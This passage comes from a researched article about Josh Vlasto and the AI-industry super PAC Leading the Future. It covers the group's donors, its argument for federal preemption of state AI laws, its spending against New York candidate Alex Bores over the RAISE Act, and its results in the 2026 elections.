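By then Geoff Vetter was speaking for Fairshake. He said after the results that members of Congress would have a choice to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress", which is close to the warning that critics accuse the group of sending. The May 2026 filing lists $15,000 to Clyde Group for communications and nothing to BV Strategies. Vlasto had headed Leading the Future, which adopted much of Fairshake's method for the AI industry, since August 2025. He may have kept some advisory role at Fairshake, but he seems to have given up the daily work well before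 the elections, and he deserves little of the credit or blame for the results.

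## Leading the Future and the campaign over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The announcement, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named its main supporters: Andreessen Horowitz (which had also funded Fairshake), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. A Common Dreams opinion article hostile to the group says that Chris Lehane of OpenAI reportedly picked Vlasto and Moffatt to lead it.

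Earlier in 2025 the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with the support of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI. The Senate killed it after objections from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Its defeat gave donors who wanted to stop state regulation a good reason to want a different Congress.

The parent committee funds its affiliates Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. In October 2025 the group added Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs ads about legislation and does not have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

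Vlasto and Moffatt seem to divide the work by party. Moffatt spoke to Fox News about the group's support for Republicans such as Jim Kingston, a House candidate in Georgia. Vlasto signed the spending reports that Think Big sent to the Federal Election Commission in June 2026, including its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). By signing, he certified under penalty of perjury that the committee had not coordinated the spending with a candidate. He therefore has more formal responsibility than he is known to have had at Fairshake, where he was mainly a spokesman.

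Leading the Future took much of its method from Fairshake, including a few very large donors, one affiliate for each party, and a fund big enough to scare candidates. Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, a statement from the consumer group at the launch, called the crypto model "successful moneyed corporate corruption". The ads also tend not to mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that introduced Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The ad never explicitly mentioned AI, and Gober won the Republican nomination.

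WIRED described Leading the Future as unusually outspoken about opposing candidates who champion state AI laws. The group also works in state politics and sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It soon had a rival with tens of millions of dollars.

### The case for one national law

Vlasto argues that states are passing differing AI laws, and that this "patchwork," as the industry calls it, slows American companies and so helps China. He concludes that Congress should replace the state rules with a single national framework, an approach lawyers call federal preemption.

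At the launch of Leading the Future, Vlasto and Moffatt jointly warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". In November 2025 they told CNBC (2025) that a New York bill was an example of state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China". Speaking alone, Vlasto told WIRED in January 2026 that the group wanted a national framework and to "avoid the patchwork of states", and said in May that such a framework would help win "the race against China".

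State and local AI laws do form a patchwork, but a less chaotic one than the word implies. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who opposes preemption, cited state and local measures from Tennessee, Utah and New York in a November 2025 letter. But laws on different subjects don't necessarily conflict, and the two best-known laws on the most advanced models, California's and New York's, ended up fairly similar.

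Matsui (2025) argued that California's law protects the public "without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers", and the sponsors of New York's bill argued the same about theirs. In their statements, Vlasto and Moffatt did not estimate how much such laws would slow companies down. Writing a safety plan is surely a small cost for a company that can afford to train the most advanced models, although the threat of large fines might make it more cautious about releasing them.

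The argument about China depends on that missing estimate, because a delay of a few days would hardly matter in a race between countries. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* counted President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China as a major win for the AI industry, and those chips presumably help Chinese developers more than a New York reporting rule would. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign to make politicians refuse Leading the Future's money, accuses the super PAC of paying TikTok influencers to stoke fear of an AI arms race with China.

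The objection to preemption is that Congress might remove the state rules without replacing them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, an approach many Democrats had recently supported for children's online privacy.

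Vlasto answered some of this in the same interview, published on July 9, 2026. He called for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" and said it was urgent because AI was still in its "early innings" but spreading quickly. He denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed out that it supported the final version of New York's. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads the rival group Public First Action, accepted that preemption would be natural if Washington passed comprehensive rules. Their stated positions differ mostly on how strict federal rules must be before they override state laws.

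In his statements, Vlasto calls for "strong and smart guardrails" and for protecting "kids, users and communities", but does not say what the developer of a very powerful model should have to do. Coverage from the launch to November 2026 does not quote him on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest he came was a jab at a candidate's "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", which used a dismissive word for people who fear that AI could end in disaster. The remark shows what he thinks of those people as political opponents, but he may never have said publicly how big he thinks the risk is.

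### The campaign against Alex Bores

That candidate was Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman and former engineer at the data company Palantir. He was running in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. On November 17, 2025, Vlasto and Moffatt announced that Bores was their first target and that they planned to spend millions against him.

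They targeted Bores because he sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. The version the legislature passed required large AI developers to maintain and follow safety plans and to disclose critical incidents, with civil penalties of up to $30 million, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. In a statement to TechCrunch, the two men said the bill would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI, leave users open to foreign manipulation and undermine national security (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*).

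Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after getting lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. CNBC reported that these changes, which brought the act closer to California's law, won over Leading the Future. But the group kept attacking Bores, the act's sponsor, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version. Most of the spending against him came after the law had been changed to a version the group said it could accept. The attacks make more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to change New York's law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the message as a threat to target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

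Bores used the announcement to raise money and thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to the issue. He said that if the group's backers feared regulation by someone who knew their industry, they were "telling on themselves", according to Common Dreams. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, congratulated him the same day he became a target.

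The first ad, in December, attacked Bores's support for AI regulation and cost nearly $120,000. The second, in January 2026, was about immigration. It said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, and "powering their deportations". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that Think Big had spent $326,000 on it. By February, spending on a Palantir ad had reached $1 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

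Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. His time at Palantir overlapped with the company's ICE contract, but he said he had never worked on it and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he worked on. He also said he had quit over Palantir's work with ICE, although City & State noted that the controversy began well before he quit. The ad claimed that he personally built and sold technology for ICE, but the known facts show only that he worked for a company that did.

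Vlasto, speaking for himself this time, offered no evidence that Bores had worked on the contract, but called on him to disclose all his work at Palantir, his pay there, and whether ICE had used any of the products. He also accused Bores of posturing after "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks", and of wanting to hand AI oversight to "Albany bureaucrats".

The group took a risk in making the charge of hypocrisy, because Lonsdale, one of its main supporters, co-founded Palantir and supports Trump. When asked about this, Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. City & State called this a "technical distinction", but even that seems to overstate the difference. The launch announcement had listed Lonsdale as a supporter of the whole operation, and the parent committee funds both affiliates, so a donation to one leaves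 more money for the other. That winter, American Mission was promoting a "Trump conservative" in Texas while Think Big was attacking a New York Democrat over Trump's deportations.

By June, Think Big had switched to calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials during one break in a televised debate were about him. Think Big reported on June 11 that it had spent $6.55 million on the race, and the final figure was more than $8.1 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

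His supporters spent far more. According to Stan, the rival Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counted nearly $19 million from three AI-focused super PACs.

Bores lost on June 23 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The result didn't give Leading the Future an opponent of AI regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

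The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before the super PAC got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and the $19 million of advertising supporting Bores must explain some of the rise. But Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Bores could easily have lost even if Think Big had stayed out.

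Vlasto didn't claim the result as a victory. When asked about it, he said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fairshake, by contrast, had boasted of ending Katie Porter's career. Calvin thought Leading the Future's restraint showed that it knew it hadn't beaten Bores, but boasting about AI money would also have been a poor way to win over voters in a district where Democrats had just nominated a supporter of the RAISE Act.

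### Other races and the November results

Elsewhere the group mostly backed candidates who were likely to win. It did well in the first primaries, in early March, but AI and crypto money "lost often" in Illinois two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two races were undecided. Like Fairshake's win rate, this record is weak evidence that the advertising worked because, as Kovacevich pointed out, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents.

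In an April letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), advocacy groups urged five House Democrats to disavow the super PAC's support, saying Trump's biggest backers were paying for it. The super PAC kept recruiting Democrats, and in May it endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, all of whom had said AI needs regulation. Vlasto said the group was building a coalition that believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. By June 10 Think Big had reported spending just over $1 million on Torres's race, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which Vlasto also signed.

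These endorsements fit his claim that the group doesn't oppose all regulation. They also make sense if the group expected Democrats to win the House and wanted allies there when Congress wrote a national law.

Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that the network had announced more than $140 million in fundraising in April, but that OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, found a little over $75 million in federal filings. Money given to the nonprofit would not appear in those filings, and some donors may not yet have paid what they had promised. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the parent committee had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each affiliate.

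Leading the Future's main opponent was Carson's Public First network, which also has an arm for each party but wants stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million on condition that the money went to educating the public and not to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a related super PAC. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and in July it started a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, drew support from tech workers.

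Leading the Future became much more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told him that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI, especially its data centers, had become.

According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog said broke disclosure rules. This arrangement can hide who finally gets the money. The June reports that Vlasto signed have a similar gap, because they list a single payee, Lantern Production Consultants LLC of Sparks, Nevada, for everything from television ads to text messages. It isn't clear whether Lantern is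 one of the Delaware companies.

Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the group's largest outlay on a competitive race in November. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races also lost, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. It was a strong Democratic year, so many of these Republicans would have lost anyway. But attacking AI could now help a candidate, which had rarely been true of attacking crypto.

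Some in the industry had already lost faith in the approach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though the company's president was among Leading the Future's biggest donors. The group finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, Stan reported.

Vlasto's latest reported public statement is his CNBC interview of July 9. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has handled some of the group's comments since then. No report up to early December 2026 says that Vlasto has left, so he is probably still running the group with Moffatt.
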